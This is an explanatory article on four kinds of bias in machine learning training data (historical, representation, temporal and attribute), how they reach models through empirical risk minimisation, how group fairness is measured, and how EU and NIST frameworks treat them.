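# Historical, representation, temporal and attribute bias in training data, and how they reach machine learning models

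## How a model learns from a sample of people

Training data are the recorded examples from which a machine learning model learns to make predictions. Lenders use such models to estimate who will repay a loan, hospitals use them to estimate who is ill, and employers use them to sort applications. When a model works less well for some groups of people than for others, the cause is often in the examples, and researchers call this bias in the training data. One common classification divides it into historical, representation, temporal and attribute bias. All four reach the model through the same learning procedure.

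### Examples, features and labels

Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, follow an invented loan-approval system from data collection to daily use, and a lender is the running example here too. Each training example is one past borrower. The features are the facts the model receives about that person, such as income, occupation and debt history. The label is the outcome the model has to predict, here whether the borrower repaid the loan. Training searches for a rule that predicts the label from the features. The lender then applies the rule to new applicants, whose labels nobody knows yet.

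A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, race or age, that researchers use to compare groups for fairness. Even when it is left out of the features, a model may still be able to infer it from the others. The chapter *Classification*, in Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, gives the example of visits to the website Pinterest, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States. One visit is weak evidence of a person's gender, but a whole browsing history contains many such correlations, which together predict gender well. A feature that stands in for something else in this way is called a proxy.

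Statisticians treat the examples as draws from a probability distribution, which lists every possible combination of features and label with its frequency. The training distribution is the one the training examples came from. The use population is the group of people the lender later applies the model to. Suresh and Guttag point out that the two don't necessarily match.

### Independent and identically distributed

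Most of the theory assumes that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). These are two conditions, and a dataset can meet one but not the other.

Examples are independent if knowing one does not help in guessing another. If a surveyor picks households at random and asks both spouses what rent they pay, the answers are not independent, because the first nearly determines the second. Examples are identically distributed if they all come from the same distribution. Suppose a pollster phones fifty random residents of a city on Monday and fifty random residents of a farming district on Tuesday. The answers are independent, but Monday's and Tuesday's come from different populations.

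Data from social networks are neither independent nor identically distributed (i.i.d.). Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Fairness Amidst Non-IID Graph Data* that connected people carry information about one another and differ in how they are connected. Fairness research has mostly assumed i.i.d. data. This assumption is often a workable approximation for tables, images and text, but it needs more care for video, because neighbouring frames of a clip are nearly identical.

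### Empirical risk minimisation

The standard recipe for learning from examples is empirical risk minimisation. The developer fixes a family $F$ of candidate rules, say all linear formulas or all neural networks of a certain shape, and a loss function $\ell$ that puts a price on each mistake. The computer then looks for the rule with the lowest average loss on the $n$ training examples:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f \in F} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

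Here $x_i$ stands for the features of person $i$ and $y_i$ for the recorded label. If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, the average loss is the share of training examples that the rule gets wrong.

Suppose the only feature is occupation, and the file holds 100 taxi drivers, of whom 70 repaid. A rule that predicts repayment for taxi drivers makes 30 errors and a rule that predicts default makes 70, so the computer keeps the first rule. As the file grows, the observed share of repayers approaches the true share in the training distribution, so the computer settles on the rule that makes the fewest errors on that distribution. *Classification* states the general result that the rule with the fewest errors predicts the positive outcome exactly when its probability, given the features, is above one half.

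*Empirical Risk Minimization* (Rossi, 2021) sets out the formal question of whether a learned model's expected loss on new examples reaches the lowest possible value as the data grow. With i.i.d. examples it comes close, provided the family of rules is rich enough to contain a good one but not so rich that the model merely memorises the training data. The theory's only requirement of the distribution is that it stay fixed. The model will therefore approach the best predictor for that distribution whether it describes all applicants or only past borrowers, this year's economy or that of 1995, careful loan officers or bigoted ones.

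I.i.d. sampling therefore does not guarantee that a dataset is representative or just. Lecture slides from Columbia University give i.i.d. sampling as the usual interpretation of a "representative" sample, but such a sample represents only the distribution that someone chose to sample. A bank that draws 10,000 files at random from its old loans has an i.i.d. sample of the people it lent money to. The applicants it turned away have no repayment record, so they cannot appear in the sample, although the model will be used to assess people like them. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) discusses this problem under the name "selective labels" and finds it in pretrial decisions too, where only defendants whom a judge released could be arrested again.

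An accurate random sample can still reflect injustice. If a statistician drew adults at random from an entire country and recorded each income exactly, the sample would contain the pay gap between men and women at about its true size, and a model trained on it to predict income would learn the gap too.

### What a held-out test measures

Developers test their models on people whose records were not used in training. The lender in Suresh and Guttag's example has 1,000 records. It trains on 600, uses 100 to choose between candidate models, and keeps 300 untouched until the end. Accuracy on those 300 is a sound estimate of accuracy on the training distribution, but not necessarily on other groups or periods. Because the split was random, the 300 borrowers come from the same branches and years as the rest, and the same clerks recorded their labels. If the file leaves out rural customers or ends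 before a recession, so does the test set. If the clerks wrongly recorded some borrowers as defaulters, a model scores higher on the test for repeating those errors than for classifying the borrowers correctly.

*Statistical Learning*, a chapter of Princeton University lecture notes, illustrates this with an invented study. A team surveys 200 random residents of Princeton, fits a formula on 160 of them that predicts weight from height, exercise and calories, and finds that it is typically off by about 10 pounds on the other 40. The same formula could miss by more than 20 pounds for residents over seven feet tall, because there are too few of them to change the average error much. Nobody should expect the formula to hold in Timbuktu, and it also doesn't predict what would happen in Princeton if gaining weight became fashionable and everyone ate more and exercised less, because the team fitted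 it to people who were not doing that.

Overall accuracy can hide a model's failure on a small group, even when the test set perfectly matches the population the model is used on. It is the average of the accuracy within each group, weighted by the group's share of the test set, so a small group has little effect on it. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives the extreme case, in which a model predicts correctly for all 90 people from group A and wrongly for all 10 from group B. Overall accuracy is 90 per cent, while accuracy for group B is zero.

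*Whence Is A Model Fair?* (2025) extends the argument to fairness research, much of which also relies on random splits. A test set drawn this way is likely to have biases similar to those of the training set, so the reported levels of fairness can be inaccurate. The paper proposes also testing on people selected by propensity score, which is roughly the estimated probability that a person belongs to a particular group given their other features. This changes which people in the dataset are compared, but it cannot add people who are missing from the dataset.

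### Measuring differences between groups

When an average is misleading, it helps to report results for each group separately, but there are several measures to report, and they can support different conclusions. Suppose the lender's model gives every applicant a score of 0.8 or 0.2, meant as the probability of repayment, and the lender approves everyone who scores 0.8. Suppose also that we know whether the refused applicants would have repaid, which a lender rarely learns. The table shows 200 invented applicants, 100 in each group.

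| Group | Score | Decision | People | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | approve | 75 | 60 | 15 |
| A | 0.2 | refuse | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| B | 0.8 | approve | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| B | 0.2 | refuse | 75 | 15 | 60 |

The selection-rate gap is the difference between the groups in the share who receive the favourable prediction. The lender approves 75 per cent of group A and 25 per cent of group B, so the gap is 50 percentage points.

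The error-rate gap is the difference between groups in how often the model is wrong, either overall or for one type of error. The model is wrong about 20 people in each group, so the overall gap is zero, but the types of error differ. Among people who would repay, the lender refuses 5 of 65 in group A (8 per cent) and 15 of 35 in group B (43 per cent), a gap of 35 percentage points that disadvantages group B. Among people who would default, the lender approves 15 of 35 in group A and 5 of 65 in group B.

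A model's scores are calibrated if 80 per cent of the people who receive 0.8 repay, and likewise for every other score. Here the model is perfectly calibrated in both groups. Among people who scored 0.8, 60 of 75 repaid in one group and 20 of 25 in the other, which are both 80 per cent. Among those who scored 0.2, 5 of 25 and 15 of 75 repaid, which are both 20 per cent.

The same set of predictions therefore shows a large gap on one measure, a somewhat smaller gap on another and no gap on two others. Some conflict between the measures is mathematically hard to avoid when groups repay at different rates. This issue falls under attribute bias.

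### What a breakdown by group can and cannot show

Barocas and colleagues use the term "disaggregated evaluation" for assessing and reporting performance separately for each group. The method has a good record, and they credit it, for example, with showing that five commercial speech-recognition systems made far more errors with Black speakers than with white ones. It can establish that a model performs poorly for a group, but interpreting a gap between groups, or the lack of one, is harder.

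A gap between groups does not prove that the developers built the model badly. In the table, creditworthy members of group B are refused more than five times as often as those of group A, yet no model could produce better scores if the features contain no further information. The gap arises because a larger share of group B has the low score. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) examined a range of causal structures by which groups can differ and found that even the best possible predictor did not ensure equal performance across groups in any of them.

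Pfohl and colleagues therefore suggest a controlled comparison. An evaluator reweights the whole population so that its features, labels or scores have the same distribution as in the group of interest, then checks whether the group's results still differ. On US census survey data, differences in features accounted for more of the performance gaps in predicting an income above $50,000 than in predicting enrolment in public health insurance. They acknowledge that the method may fail to distinguish a gap that any model would show from one that exists because the model fits a group poorly, for instance because it had too few examples.

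Small or absent gaps deserve as much suspicion, because the labels may be wrong. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) demonstrates this with CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The task was to mark which pixels belong to an object, and the researchers had both clean and corrupted labels. When they raised the corruption from 50 to 75 per cent, the gap between groups shrank from 11.4 to 10.0 points when measured against the corrupted labels, but grew from 5.5 to 17.0 when measured against the clean ones. The paper calls this the "biased ruler effect". An evaluator outside the laboratory has only the corrupted labels to measure against.

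Leaving people out of the data does similar damage. Barocas and colleagues note that if face identification is tested only on photographs in which software has already found a face, the test omits everyone whose face the software missed. More generally, Pfohl and colleagues write that when selection or measurement has distorted the data, an evaluator may be unable to detect the resulting errors from those data without knowing how the distortion arose.

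The make-up of the test set also affects fairness results. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) compares the same bias-reduction methods, all based on large language models, on two kinds of test set from Adult, a widely used dataset for predicting income. Each set held 512 people, either balanced by group and outcome or drawn at random. The methods had significantly better fairness results on the balanced sets in 66.7 per cent of the comparisons.

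Chance also affects measured accuracy, especially for small groups. If a model is correct for 80 per cent of a group and the test set contains 20 of its members, the measured accuracy could easily fall anywhere between 65 and 95 per cent. With 2,000 members, the range narrows to about 78 to 82. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) finds that the usual comparison of a single gap with a fixed threshold raises false alarms for small groups, especially those defined by several attributes at once, and misses real disparities in large ones. He replaces the threshold with a statistical test that adapts to group size and identifies cases where there are too few data to decide.

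The cause of a gap between groups can't be identified from the gap alone, even when the gap is real and well measured. Suresh and Guttag imagine two colleagues at a hospital who each break down a model's results by sex and find them worse for women. The first colleague's model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She adds records of women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. The second colleague's model rates female job applicants lower than male ones. He adds many more women to the data, but nothing changes, because the labels are ratings by human assessors and the new ones reflect the same prejudice.

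### Two senses of "bias"

In statistics, bias is systematic error. An estimate is biased if its average over repeated samples differs from the true value, and collecting more data of the same kind does not remove the bias. A bathroom scale that adds two kilograms to everyone's weight is biased in this sense but treats no one unfairly. In ordinary speech, and in much writing about algorithms, a biased decision is an unfair one.

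Mitchell and colleagues apply the distinction to datasets. They define statistical bias as a systematic mismatch between the sample and the world as it currently is, caused by unrepresentative sampling or faulty measurement. What they call societal bias is objectionable social structures recorded in the data, and it can be present even when the data are representative and accurate.

Crime statistics can have both statistical and societal bias. A model that uses arrests to measure crime inherits an error wherever the police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct. Mitchell and colleagues argue that measuring crime perfectly would remove this statistical bias, but the data would still reflect societal bias, including in how the law defines a crime. People may disagree with them, but a more accurate dataset would not resolve the disagreement, because it would be about what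 a society owes its members.

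## Where the list of four biases comes from

The list of historical, representation, temporal and attribute bias mixes the statistical and societal senses of "bias" because its parts come from papers with different aims. The definitions of historical and representation bias come from a study of how machine learning harms people. The definition of temporal bias comes from a critique of research on social media, and that of attribute bias comes from a paper on a method for correcting network data. A survey of models for network data brought the four together in 2022.

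### Definitions from 1996 to 2019

In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum sorted bias in computer systems by its origin. Pre-existing bias comes from society, and technical bias comes from the technology itself. Emergent bias appears once people use a system, for example because the population or its values have changed since it was designed. Olteanu, Castillo and colleagues (2019), in *Social Data*, know of no earlier comprehensive account of the problem.

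Later definitions overlap with this scheme. Suresh and Guttag suggest that pre-existing bias, where it describes stereotypes that end up in datasets, may correspond to what they call historical bias. Emergent bias resembles temporal bias because both can result from a change in the population.

Suresh and Guttag first circulated their framework in 2019. The 2021 version lists seven sources of harm, arranged by the project stage where each occurs. Historical bias arises when the state of the world leads to a model that does harm, even if the data are perfectly measured and sampled. Representation bias arises when the sample underrepresents part of the population and the model then works badly for that part.

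Olteanu and colleagues were concerned with the validity of research findings more than with harm. They reviewed studies based on posts, links and other traces that people leave online, and defined data bias as a systematic distortion in a sample that makes it less representative. They defined temporal bias as systematic distortions across user populations or behaviours over time. Under their general definition, an accurate random sample of an unequal society has no data bias, but Suresh and Guttag would find historical bias in it if a model trained on it did harm.

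Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning*, drew on both papers for a list of 23 types of bias. Some have little to do with training data, such as funding bias, in which researchers report results that suit a sponsor. The survey also slightly changed the definition of temporal bias, from "distortions" to "differences" over time. The change matters because a difference between two years distorts a result only when someone uses data from one year to draw conclusions about the other.

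Mehrabi and colleagues give 23 definitions of bias, but none for attribute bias. They warn that the definitions are intertwined, because a model's decisions affect the data that developers later collect to train new models.

### The survey that assembled the list

Attribute bias comes from research on graph neural networks, models that learn from networks. In a social network, each node is a person with attributes such as age and income, and each link is a relationship such as friendship. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *EDITS*, proposed a way to reduce bias in such a network before training a model on it. They define a network as having attribute bias if the distribution of any attribute differs between demographic groups.

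This definition was written for networks, but it doesn't use the links. Deleting every link would leave an ordinary table with one row per person, and the same test would give the same answer, so the definition also applies to tables without any changes.

Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2022) brought the four biases together in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks*. They reasoned that biases widespread in i.i.d. data should also occur in networks, because nodes often have features, as the rows of a table do, and researchers sample and label network data in much the same way as other data. They credited historical and representation bias to Suresh and Guttag, temporal bias to Olteanu and colleagues, and attribute bias to Dong and colleagues. However, their sentence defining temporal bias matches the one in Mehrabi and colleagues' survey, except that it has "differences" instead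 of "distortions".

In *Counterfactual Learning on Graphs*, Guo, Xiao and colleagues (2023) then cited the earlier survey and wrote that the biases commonly observed in ordinary, i.i.d. data fall into these four categories, and that they are widely present in image, text and video datasets. They also loosened the definitions. They defined historical bias as bias "due to historical reasons" and temporal bias as any bias that results from changes over time, and they did not define attribute bias.

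Neither survey argues that the four categories are complete. Guo and two of his co-authors had also worked on the earlier survey, so the agreement between the two surveys is weak evidence that fairness researchers in general divide the subject this way. The list is a convenient selection from a larger vocabulary, and the original papers are a better guide to what its terms mean.

### What "i.i.d." means in the list

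Both surveys use "i.i.d. data" mainly to mean data without links between the examples. Dai and colleagues give images as an example and contrast them with networks.

Taken literally, the name does not fit temporal bias. This bias requires the distribution to change over time, and a dataset with a changing distribution would not be i.i.d., so it seems that i.i.d. data could never have it.

The difficulty disappears if the assumption applies to the training data and the later cases separately. Suppose the training examples are independent draws from a distribution $P_{\text{then}}$, and the cases the model meets in use are independent draws from $P_{\text{now}}$. Each set is i.i.d. by itself. Temporal bias is possible when

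$$P_{\text{then}} \neq P_{\text{now}}$$

because populations or behaviour have changed in between. The theory of empirical risk minimisation still guarantees a good model for $P_{\text{then}}$, but this guarantee does not extend to $P_{\text{now}}$.

The same reading applies to a file that covers several years. Suppose a lender combines equal numbers of loans to taxi drivers from 2015 and 2020, and 80 per cent of the 2015 loans were repaid but 60 per cent of the 2020 loans. A loan drawn at random from the combined file has a 70 per cent chance of having been repaid. Repeated random draws are i.i.d., but they come from a mixture that matches neither year. A model trained on the file will predict that taxi drivers repay. If only 40 per cent repay in 2026, the model will be wrong about most of them.

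The other three biases can occur without a change in the distribution. The bank's old loan files and the national income sample were i.i.d., and attribute bias is a difference between groups within a single distribution.

### Linking and structural bias

The attributes of a network's nodes can have all four biases. Dai and colleagues add linking bias and structural bias, which both depend on the links between nodes.

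Olteanu and colleagues introduced linking bias as a problem with how researchers record relationships. A researcher studying online friendship can count either the friends each user has declared or the pairs of users who interact. Olteanu and colleagues cite research that found the network of declared links was significantly denser than the network of interactions. Either network may also differ from people's offline relationships.

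Guo and colleagues use the same term for people's preference for connecting with others like themselves, such as people of a similar age. This is a different problem, because even a complete and accurate record of friendships would reflect that preference.

A graph neural network combines each person's attributes with those of their neighbours, often several times, so information spreads along the links. Dong and colleagues define structural bias as a difference between groups in the distribution of any attribute after this spreading.

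They demonstrated the effect with two simulated networks, each containing 500 men and 500 women with two numerical attributes per person. In one network, the men's values centred on 1.5 and the women's on −1.5, and links formed at random, regardless of sex. Spreading the information reduced the difference between the sexes. With simple averaging, for example, a typical man with one typical male neighbour and one typical female neighbour moves to 0.5, and a typical woman in the same position moves to −0.5, so the gap falls from 3 to 1.

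In the other network, the values for men and women had the same distribution, centred on zero, so there was no attribute bias. The researchers then linked the men with the highest values into one community, the women with the lowest values into another, and everyone else into a third, with few links between communities. When the information spread, the men with high values mostly received other high values and the women with low values mostly received other low ones, while the values of the remaining men and women mixed. As a result, the distributions for men and women differed. A dataset can therefore pass a test for attribute bias and still give a graph neural network different inputs for different groups.

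The formal definition of structural bias is broader than this demonstration and counts any difference that remains after spreading, even if the links have reduced it, as they did in the first network. Dai and colleagues' narrower version counts only cases in which spreading increases the difference. They expect such increases in real social networks, where young people tend to befriend other young people. The model then learns similar descriptions of people of the same age, so its predictions depend heavily on age.

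### The four biases as four comparisons

Each of the four definitions compares two things, and the table sets the comparisons side by side.

| Bias | What is compared | With what | Source of the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | The world that the data record | A just world | Suresh and Guttag |
| Representation | The sample | The use population | Suresh and Guttag |
| Temporal | Populations or behaviour at the time of the data | Populations or behaviour at the time of use | Olteanu and colleagues |
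| Attribute | One group's values of a feature | Another group's values | Dong and colleagues |

Three of these comparisons are between distributions that a researcher could in principle measure. The comparison with a just world instead requires a moral judgement about what that world would look like. Two analysts could therefore agree on every number in a salary file and still disagree about whether it contains historical bias.

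A dataset can have several of these biases. Suresh and Guttag give the example of data that represented Boston well 30 years ago but probably do not reflect its population today. They classify this as representation bias, since the sample does not match the people the model is used on. It is also temporal bias, because the mismatch arose over time.

Historical and attribute bias can overlap in a similar way. Accurate income records that contain a pay gap between men and women have attribute bias because men's and women's incomes are distributed differently. They also have historical bias if the gap is unjust and a model trained on them does harm as a result. Attribute bias can also occur without injustice. For example, older loan applicants tend to have longer credit histories than younger ones because they have had more time to build them.

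### What the list leaves out

Suresh and Guttag's framework includes five other sources of harm: measurement, aggregation, learning, evaluation and deployment bias. Measurement bias is the most serious omission from a list of biases in training data, because it too is found there.

Their formal description of data collection shows how it differs from the biases on the list. Let $X$ and $Y$ stand for the qualities that a developer would like to know about people, such as financial reliability and ability to repay. A sampling process $s$ determines whose records enter the dataset. Two measurement processes, $r$ and $t$, then turn the qualities into recorded features and labels:

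$$X \xrightarrow{\;r\;} X', \qquad Y \xrightarrow{\;t\;} Y'$$

Historical bias lies in the distribution of $X$ and $Y$ across the whole population. Representation bias lies in the choice of population or in $s$, and measurement bias in $r$ or $t$. Collecting more examples changes the sample but not $r$ or $t$, so the new records contain the same measurement error.

Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with factories that measure the quality of work by counting workers' mistakes. Suppose the workers at two sites are equally careful, but inspectors visit one site far more often and so record more mistakes there. The data may cover every worker and be up to date. Of the four biases, only attribute bias would clearly show up, because the recorded counts differ between the sites, but a test for it would not reveal that the counts are misleading.

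Dai and colleagues mention labelling as a step that network data share with other data, but none of their categories covers errors in labels. This makes it hard to place Suresh and Guttag's example of a hiring model that learned from prejudiced ratings of job applicants. The example does not fit historical bias, because the ratings do not accurately record an unequal world, or representation bias, because adding more women to the data did not help.

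The other omissions are easier to defend because they concern what developers and users do with the data. Dai and colleagues refer readers to Mehrabi and colleagues for biases that arise in training and evaluation.

Aggregation bias occurs when developers fit a single model to groups for which the same feature has different meanings. Mehrabi and colleagues give the example of HbA1c, a blood measurement used to diagnose and monitor diabetes. Its levels differ in complicated ways by sex and ethnicity, so a single model is unlikely to suit everyone, even if every group is equally represented in the data.

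Learning bias occurs when a choice made during training widens gaps in performance. For instance, compressing a model to save memory can make it worse for people with uncommon features, because a model with limited capacity preserves information about the most common features.

Evaluation bias comes from test data that do not match the population a model is used on. Developers tested facial analysis software on two image collections, Adience and IJB-A, in which dark-skinned women appeared in only 7.4 per cent and 4.4 per cent of the images respectively. High overall scores on these collections therefore hid how badly commercial products performed on dark-skinned women.

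Deployment bias occurs when people use a model for something other than its intended purpose. For example, some courts have used tools designed to predict future crime when deciding how long a sentence should be.

### Official schemes and Article 10

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers a broader scheme as voluntary guidance. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022) divides bias into three categories: systemic, statistical and computational, and human. Systemic bias results from institutional practices that favour some social groups over others, with or without conscious prejudice. Statistical and computational bias is systematic error, typically from an unrepresentative sample. Human bias includes errors of judgement by the people who build a system or interpret its results.

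Schwartz and colleagues place historical bias under systemic bias. They place representation and temporal bias under statistical and computational bias, along with measurement and linking bias. Their scheme does not include the fourth, attribute bias. The omission fits their definitions, because a difference between groups may be neither an institutional wrong nor an error.

They also argue that efforts to reduce bias focus too much on computational matters, such as whether a dataset is representative, and neglect institutions and human judgement. This criticism partly applies to the list of four. The historical category includes society's influence, but none of the four covers errors of human judgement, such as a loan officer trusting a model's score too readily.

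The European Union's AI Act regulates biases in data by their likely effects, whatever their origin, and does not classify them. The European Commission's *Article 10* page gives the current text of the Act's data governance rules for high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes systems for assessing creditworthiness. Developers must examine their training, validation and test data for biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and must take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases.

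Other provisions match particular biases on the list more closely. The data must be "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose, including of the people the developer intends to use it on, which addresses representation bias. They must also take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will be used. None of those four terms refers to time, but "behavioural" would cover a change in behaviour since the data were collected, and the article lists updating among the data-preparation steps developers must manage.

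Article 10 also sets two requirements relevant to measurement bias, which the list omits. Developers must manage the assumptions they make about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent", and the data must be as free of errors as possible. A difference between groups in some feature is not in itself a breach, so attribute bias matters under the article only if it is likely to cause one of the specified harms or makes the data unsuitable for their purpose.

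These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring, but EU legislators postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, says they will now apply to those uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation from 2 August 2028.

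## Historical bias in accurate records

Suppose a company's payroll lists every employee and salary correctly, and among people who do the same work, men earn $60,000 on average and women $54,000. The company trains a model on these records to propose salaries for new recruits. If the loss is squared error, the best prediction for each group is the group's average, so the model proposes about $6,000 less for a woman than for a man.

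In Suresh and Guttag's definition, historical bias causes harm even when measurement and sampling are perfect. The definition also covers flawed data, which matters because real datasets almost always contain errors. To apply it, an analyst imagines every error corrected and every gap in the sample filled, then considers whether the model would still do harm. Any harm that would remain comes from historical bias, and the rest comes from measurement or sampling.

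A model can cause allocative harm, by withholding a job, a loan or a fair salary from people, or representational harm, by stigmatising or stereotyping them. Suresh and Guttag write that judgements about historical bias often concern representational harm. The payroll model, however, causes allocative harm.

### From an accurate record to a harm

The reasoning behind the definition has three premises and a conclusion:

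1. The record is accurate.
2. The inequality in it is unjust, or should not guide the decision at hand.
3. A model trained on the record reproduces the inequality.
4. Therefore, using the model does harm.

Whether a record is accurate depends on what it is taken to measure. A payroll accurately records what people earned, but a manager who treats it as a measure of what each person's work was worth may be badly wrong. Many disputes about historical bias are about what the data measure.

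Premise 2 offers two grounds because an inequality can arise without injustice and still be a poor basis for decisions. For example, even if most nurses are women only because more women want to be nurses, a hospital should not rate an applicant lower for being a man.

A model is likely to reproduce historical bias in its training data, but it does not always do so. Empirical risk minimisation favours any pattern that lowers the average error, so the payroll model will use sex, or a proxy for it, if the file contains either. If the file had equal numbers of men and women but no record of sex or any proxy for it, the model would propose $57,000 for everyone, but such files are rare. Training can also make the gap larger in the predictions than in the data, which researchers call bias amplification.

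Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion follows only if someone acts on the predictions. An auditor could use the same payroll model for good, to work out how much the company owes its female staff. A sceptic might add that the model leaves new recruits no worse off, since the old managers would have offered them the same salaries. One reply is that the comparison should be with fair treatment, not past treatment. Another is that a manager can change her mind, whereas a model may stay fixed. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) point out that companies often stop a system from learning once it is in operation, and so may lock in an imperfect procedure that nobody routinely re-examines.

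### Can accurate data be biased?

A statistician may object that the payroll has no bias in the statistical sense, so calling it biased mixes a fact with a value judgment and could send engineers looking for an error that does not exist.

The objection is fair about the word "bias". Caliskan and colleagues use it for morally neutral associations (such as people's preference for flowers over insects), for objectionable ones about race, and for simply true ones about which jobs men and women hold. But even if we don't call the payroll biased, the company still has to decide whether it should set salaries by it, and that decision also involves a norm.

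In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) offer a way to separate fact from norm by distinguishing three spaces. The construct space contains the qualities on which a decision-maker would ideally decide, such as an applicant's ability. The observed space contains recorded information, such as exam scores, and the decision space contains the outcomes. Nobody can observe the construct space directly, so any claim that a decision is fair rests on an assumption about it.

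Friedler and colleagues formulate two such assumptions, which they call worldviews. Under "what you see is what you get", the observed space closely matches the construct space. If $d$ measures how far apart two people are in the relevant qualities, $\hat d$ how far apart their records are, and $g(p)$ is the record of person $p$, then for every two people $p$ and $q$

$$\left|\,d(p,q) - \hat d\big(g(p),\,g(q)\big)\right| \le \varepsilon$$

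where $\varepsilon$ is a small number such as 0.01. Under "we're all equal", the groups look essentially the same in the construct space. For any two groups $X_i$ and $X_j$,

$$W(X_i, X_j) < \varepsilon$$

where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that values must be moved to turn one group's distribution into the other's.

At a hypothetical college, applicants from group A average 65 on the entrance exam and those from group B average 55. Under the assumption "what you see is what you get", group A really is better prepared by about 10 points, and the data are not biased. Under the assumption "we're all equal", the 10-point gap must have arisen somewhere between ability and score, so the same data are biased. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) uses exact versions of the two assumptions, without the small tolerance, which makes the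 conflict clear. *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) notes that the two assumptions cannot both be true if the records show any gap at all.

Friedler and colleagues show that someone who trusts the records should treat applicants with similar records similarly, while someone who believes the groups are equal should give them similar outcomes overall. If the groups really differ, equalising outcomes gives members of the better-prepared group worse decisions than less prepared members of the other. Following the scores when they exaggerate a difference gives the favoured group better decisions than its ability warrants. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that people often mistake this disagreement for a conflict between individual and group fairness. Someone who trusts the records can also use a group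 measure such as equal calibration, so the disagreement is really about whether the records reflect true differences between the groups.

"We're all equal" has a second reading, however, and historical bias depends on it. Friedler and colleagues allow that the groups may differ in fact, for instance because of the quality of their neighbourhood schools, but that the college should decide as if they did not, because the difference is outside the applicants' control. The mathematics is the same on both readings. The diagnosis of the data is different:

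| What the college believes about the 10 points | Are the scores biased? | Rule that fits |
|---|---|---|
| A real difference that should count | No | Similar treatment for similar scores |
| An artefact of the exam, such as badly chosen questions | Yes, measurement bias | Similar admission rates |
| A real difference in schooling that should not count | Yes, historical bias | Similar admission rates |

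A better exam would remove the 10 points if they are an artefact of the test, but would still show them if they come from schooling. The formal framework therefore does not separate measurement bias from historical bias, and the two worldviews only partly answer the objection. Someone can accept that the scores are accurate and still think the college should not use them as they stand.

Choosing which quality to measure involves a value judgment. Friedler and colleagues describe one college that wants to select for achievement at the time of admission, another that wants to select for potential at birth, and a third that wants to offset differences in class background. The same exam score can be a good measure of achievement and a poor measure of potential at birth. A complaint of historical bias in accurate data is easier to assess if the person making it states which quality the decision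 should depend on, and anyone disputing the complaint should do the same.

### Word embeddings and who does which job

Suresh and Guttag illustrate historical bias with word embeddings. A word embedding is a table that gives each word a list of numbers, often about 300, so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. From about 2013, developers built embeddings into search engines, translation programs and other language software. Researchers found that the numbers also contain information about society.

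Caliskan and colleagues took a ready-made embedding that its developers had trained with a method called GloVe on 840 billion words of web text. They scored how female or male an occupation's name was in the embedding. For a word $w$, a set $A$ of female words such as "she" and "daughter", and a set $B$ of male words such as "he" and "son", the score is

$$s(w) = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w,a) \;-\; \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w,b)}{\operatorname{std}_{x \in A \cup B} \cos(w,x)}$$

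The cosine is close to 1 when two words have similar lists of numbers, so a positive score means the word is closer to the female words. The denominator, a standard deviation, puts all words on a common scale. The researchers then compared the scores of 50 occupations with the percentage of women in each, taken from official US figures for 2015, and found a correlation of 0.90. For 50 first names that both sexes use, such as Kelly and Jamie, the correlation with the percentage of women among people with each name was 0.84.

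A related test measured stereotypes that psychologists had already found in people. Female names were closer than male names to words about family, and male names were closer to words about careers. Words about the arts were likewise more closely associated with women, and words about mathematics and science with men. A second embedding, trained on Google News with a different method, gave similar results throughout.

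Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, extended the comparison over time. They used the Google News embedding for the present and a separate embedding for each decade of the twentieth century, trained on books and other American texts from that decade. In the Google News embedding, the share of women in each occupation in 2015 accounted for 46 per cent of the variation in how strongly its name was associated with women rather than men. Occupations with about equal numbers of men and women had no measurable leaning. From the 1910s to the 1990s, a given strength of association corresponded to about the same share of women in every decade. The average leaning towards men shrank after the 1950s as women entered more occupations.

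How closely text reflects employment varies widely between studies. A correlation of 0.90 corresponds to 81 per cent of the variation, well above the 46 per cent that Garg and colleagues found. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) compared 62 British occupations with official UK statistics and found a correlation of 0.57, or about a third of the variation. The studies used different texts, occupations and formulas, so the 0.90 figure is not a general measure of the relationship.

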